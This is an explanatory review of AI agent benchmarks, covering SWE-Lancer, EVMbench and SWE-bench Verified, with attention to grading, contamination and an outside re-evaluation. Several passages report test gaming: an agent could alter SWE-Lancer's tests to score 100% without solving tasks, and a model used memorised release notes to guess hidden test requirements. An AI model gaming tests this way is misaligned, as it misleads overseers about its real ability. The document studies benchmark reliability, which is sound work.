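This matters more as the 20 papers age, because the original code for almost all of them is online and may end up in training data. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to have affected the models they tested, because the papers were recent, but they warned that it might affect later models. Several generations of models have come out since then. The original code would only partly help a model, because much of it is incomplete or has bugs, and none of it includes the script that PaperBench requires.

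A fresh set of papers would help show whether memory inflates the scores. If a model did much better on the public papers than on hidden ones of similar difficulty, contamination would be a likely reason. OpenAI's held-out set could be used for this comparison, but the company doesn't appear to have published any scores from it. Wu and colleagues also keep most of their tasks hidden, but they have released one from each of their 12 research areas, with its scoring details, so that outsiders can inspect the grading.

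## How SWE-Lancer and EVMbench grade by running code

The harness for SWE-Lancer and EVMbench mostly grades by running the agent's work and checking what happens, while PaperBench uses an LLM judge to grade thousands of small requirements. Running the work makes the grades less open to dispute, but only if the tests check the right thing and the agent can't interfere with them. Outside reviewers found a gap in SWE-Lancer's protection of its tests and dispute some of the security flaws that EVMbench expects agents to find.

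### Paid jobs and dollar scores

SWE-Lancer consists of over 1,400 software jobs, which paid $1 million in total, from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (2025), Miserendino, Wang and colleagues divide the jobs into coding tasks and manager tasks.

The coding tasks range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. The agent changes a program's code, and end-to-end tests then run whole workflows as a user would. These tests depend less on how the code is written than tests of individual functions do. Experienced software engineers verified each test three times.

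On manager tasks, the model passes if it picks the proposal the real manager chose. No code runs, so these tasks are closer to a multiple-choice exam. A model choosing at random among four proposals would pass a quarter of the time, and the manager's choice may not have been the only good one.

A model earns the full price of a job if it passes the task and nothing if it fails. Suppose the benchmark had only a $50 bug fix, a $950 bug fix and a $9,000 feature. A model that fixed both bugs but failed the feature would pass 67% of the tasks and earn $1,000, or 10% of the money. A model that completed only the feature would pass 33% and earn 90%. The dollar score gives more weight to work that clients valued more, but it doesn't predict what a model could earn as a freelancer, because it leaves out the cost of running the model and the work of finding clients and agreeing on what they want.

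Miserendino and colleagues published part of the benchmark, called SWE-Lancer Diamond, with a container image for running it. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agent research, reports that at launch in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of coding tasks and 44.9% of manager tasks, earning about $403,000. The survey concludes that models were better at evaluating proposals than at writing code. Lucky guesses on the manager tasks probably explain some of that gap.

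Scores on the public coding tasks rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists 81.4% for that model, 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI revised the tasks after launch, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the launch results, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 26% to 81%. OpenAI later left SWE-Lancer out of the coding results in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

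### The test flaw and the July 2025 revision

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list of good practices. They found that SWE-Lancer did not fully separate agents from its test cases, so an agent could alter the tests and score 100% without solving any task. They did not report that any model had exploited this to get its published score. Other benchmarks had serious problems too. For example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

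OpenAI announced a revised version of SWE-Lancer on 28 July 2025, in which agents no longer needed internet access during a run. That access had been a major source of variation in scores. In their update note, Miserendino and colleagues direct readers to this repository under its old name, preparedness, so OpenAI had moved SWE-Lancer there by then.

The note doesn't mention the test cases. Removing the need for internet access wouldn't by itself stop an agent from altering them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Zhu's slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, still list it among the problems the team found, but don't specify whether the revised version still had it.

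For PaperBench, OpenAI searched the agents' logs for rule-breaking, but its GPT-5.3-Codex announcement doesn't mention a similar check for SWE-Lancer. Publishing one would make the 81.4% score easier to trust.

### EVMbench's three modes

EVMbench takes its name from the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the software that runs smart contracts on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. At launch, the benchmark included 120 serious vulnerabilities from 40 security audits. Most came from contests on Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code within a fixed time. A few came from the audit of Tempo, a blockchain built for payments.

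The benchmark has three modes:

- **Detect:** the agent reads a project's code and writes a report. An LLM judge decides whether the report identifies each known vulnerability. The score is the share it found.
- **Patch:** the agent edits the code to remove a vulnerability. The project's original tests must still pass, and an attack that used to work must now fail.
- **Exploit:** the agent attacks contracts on a local test blockchain and tries to take their funds. A program then checks how much it took.

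In exploit mode, the harness replays the agent's transactions in order in a separate grading container. Replaying the same transactions from the same starting state always produces the same final state, so anyone can repeat the grading exactly. Test blockchains have commands for changing balances and other records directly. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* explains that the harness blocks these commands, so the agent has to attack the contract itself. OpenAI also tried to cheat its own graders and fixed the weaknesses it found.

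In the table, the size of each mode comes from Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, and the best launch scores come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

| Mode | Vulnerabilities | Best model at launch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Patch | 45 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |
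| Exploit | 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% |

Agents were better at draining a contract's funds than at finding the flaw in it. OpenAI's explanation is that the exploit task has a clear goal, so the agent keeps trying until it has taken all the money. In detect mode, agents sometimes stopped after finding one problem. The modes also use different sets of vulnerabilities, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

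GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% with a hint about the flawed mechanism, and to 95.8% with further hints about the grading. The EVMbench paper concludes that the main bottleneck was finding vulnerabilities, rather than fixing or exploiting them.

OpenAI acknowledges several limits. The test blockchain starts clean instead of copying a real one, and attacks that depend on precise timing or on several blockchains are out of scope. Detect mode gives no credit for real vulnerabilities that the human auditors missed and no penalty for false alarms. An agent could therefore raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious, and a human auditor would have to check all of it.

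### Disputed vulnerabilities and changed figures

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells smart-contract audits, reviewed some of the newer entries in EVMbench and judged four of the listed vulnerabilities invalid, all in Tempo's code. It argued that in each case the contract or its programming language already has a protection that makes the described attack fail. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest, since it was also preparing its own AI security work, but it gave specific technical reasons that other experts can check against the code.

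If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent could earn credit in detect mode for reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, and an agent that correctly ignored it would lose credit. Four entries out of 120 could change a score by up to 3.3 percentage points. The patch and exploit modes should be less prone to this error, because OpenAI needed working attacks to build the tests for those modes.

OpenAI has changed the figures in its EVMbench announcement since launch. The number of vulnerabilities went from 120 to 117, GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score from 72.2% to 71.0%, and GPT-5's from 31.9% to 33.3%. The page has no note explaining the changes.

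The new scores are consistent with the removal of one of the 24 exploit vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex's score would have gone from 17.33 points out of 24 to 16.33 out of 23, and GPT-5's from 7.67 out of 24 to 7.67 out of 23. That would mean OpenAI removed a vulnerability that GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited and GPT-5 had not. This is an inference from the percentages, and it doesn't show why OpenAI would have removed the vulnerability. OpenZeppelin's review may not be the reason, because OpenZeppelin disputed four vulnerabilities and OpenAI's total fell by three. A dated list of changes in the repository would have settled the question. Anyone comparing EVMbench scores now has to find out which version produced them.

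### A second team runs the same tasks

The most thorough outside test of EVMbench so far is *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), by Peng, Wu and Zhou of Zhejiang University and the blockchain security company BlockSec. They reused OpenAI's tasks and graders, which is good evidence that outsiders can run this part of the repository. They left out patch mode but tested 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings in detect mode, compared with 14 in the original study.

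In their best detect run, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.5% of the vulnerabilities, close to the best result OpenAI reported, 45.6%. Many rankings changed between modes. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came last in detect mode but tied for fourth in exploit mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest exploit score, 61.1%. The best GPT-5.3-Codex run reached 49.7%, far below the 72.2% that OpenAI reported.

The cause of that drop is unclear. Peng and colleagues ran most combinations only once, and they used the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, instead of directly from the developers. OpenAI's safeguards may also have interfered. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that it might automatically send requests with a high cybersecurity risk to the weaker GPT-5.2.

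Peng and colleagues also tried three models with different scaffolds. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, beat the model developer's own scaffold in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Peng and colleagues conclude that scaffolds materially affect the results, but these numbers are weak evidence for that. The gaps amount to only two to six vulnerabilities out of 120, and single runs could easily differ by that much by chance. The conclusion is still plausible, given how much scaffolds mattered on MLE-bench and PaperBench.

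Chance is an even bigger problem in exploit mode, which has only 24 vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at its lowest reasoning setting, 16.7% at medium, 23.6% at high and 29.2% at the highest. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink simple attacks, but that wouldn't explain why its score rose again after medium. Random variation is at least as likely an explanation, so the changing rankings may be due more to the small number of tasks than to differences between the models.

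The LLM judge in detect mode seems more reliable than the rest of the setup. Peng and colleagues tested it on altered versions of the auditors' reports. GPT-5, the judge EVMbench uses, accepted all 120 reports that were still correct and 3 of the 120 that were not. Two newer models each accepted one incorrect report. Matching a report to a known flaw is a much narrower job than grading research code, as PaperBench's judge does. Real reports may be messier than these altered ones, though.

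### No success in 110 attempts

Peng and colleagues then built a new set of 22 real attacks, all from after mid-February 2026. The models came out before these attacks happened, so they couldn't have seen them in training. Claude Opus 4.6 found the vulnerability in 13 of the 20 incidents it was graded on. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

Peng and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts the EVMbench team's conclusion that discovery is the bottleneck. On these incidents, agents clearly found flaws more often than they could exploit them. But the new test was also stricter. Each agent worked on a copy of the real blockchain from just before the attack and had to make a net profit within six hours, without hints. It is therefore hard to know how much of the drop from 61.1% to zero came from unfamiliar vulnerabilities and how much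 from the harder conditions.

The sample of 110 also contains only 22 distinct incidents, each appearing five times. An agent that failed all 22 could have a true success rate of up to about 13%, though that would still be far below the EVMbench scores.

The result also covers only models from February 2026 or earlier. In The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close': BlockSec challenges EVMBench on AI auditing* (2026), Zhou took it as evidence that AI was far from replacing human auditors. That may have been fair in March, but newer models are much stronger at hacking. Anthropic later reported that its Claude Mythos Preview beat all other tested models on an updated version of SCONE-bench, which also tests attacks on smart contracts. By September, OpenAI had placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. To know whether the result is still zero, someone would need to test current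 models on the 22 incidents and on new ones, because the old ones could now be in training data.

### When test material is public

OpenAI has strong evidence that contamination can ruin a coding benchmark. In 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems based on real bug reports and fixes from public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The post came out on 23 February, five days after EVMbench.

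One reason was that the tests rejected correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, while others checked for features it left out.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, which helped it guess what the hidden tests required.

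Later scores suggest the same problem. The flaws OpenAI found affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that doesn't know the hidden requirements should struggle to score much above 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September. To score that high, a model has to pass most of the flawed tasks, either by remembering the answers or by guessing what the tests require.

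OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Programmers had written many of the original tests to check one particular change to a project, so they were unreliable for grading other solutions to the same problem.

SWE-Lancer is probably less prone to faulty tests because its end-to-end tests check how a program behaves. But three experts also reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, so SWE-Lancer's three rounds of checking by engineers don't guarantee that its tests are sound. OpenAI also published the Diamond tasks a year before it reported the 81.4% score, which left plenty of time for them to enter training data. OpenAI could check for this by comparing models' results on the public and unpublished tasks, but its newer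 SWE-Lancer results cover only the public coding tasks.

Most of EVMbench's vulnerabilities come from public audit reports, which the models being tested may have trained on. Peng and colleagues count about 36 of the 40 projects as older than August 2025. OpenZeppelin puts the training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 at May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 at August 2025, so the training data for both could include many of the reports. Agents have no web access during the test, and OpenAI added a marker that lets developers filter the benchmark's files out of training data, but neither measure addresses models that have already trained on the original reports.

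There is no direct evidence that memory raised EVMbench scores. Seven of the eight combinations that Peng and colleagues tested on the new incidents did better at detection there than on EVMbench. If the EVMbench scores had come mostly from memory, scores on the new incidents should have been lower. But each new incident has only one vulnerability, and some were easy to find, so the comparison can't rule out contamination.

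In its post on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI advised developers who build benchmarks from public material to run extra tests for contamination, and it called for more privately written benchmarks. Its EVMbench announcement doesn't mention any such tests. OpenAI's own reporting has moved toward private benchmarks. Its launch results for GPT-5.5 include internal tests of coding and hacking, but not EVMbench. OpenAI could still use the public repository for the harness and a few sample tasks while keeping the other tasks private, much as Wu and colleagues did with PaperBenchX.
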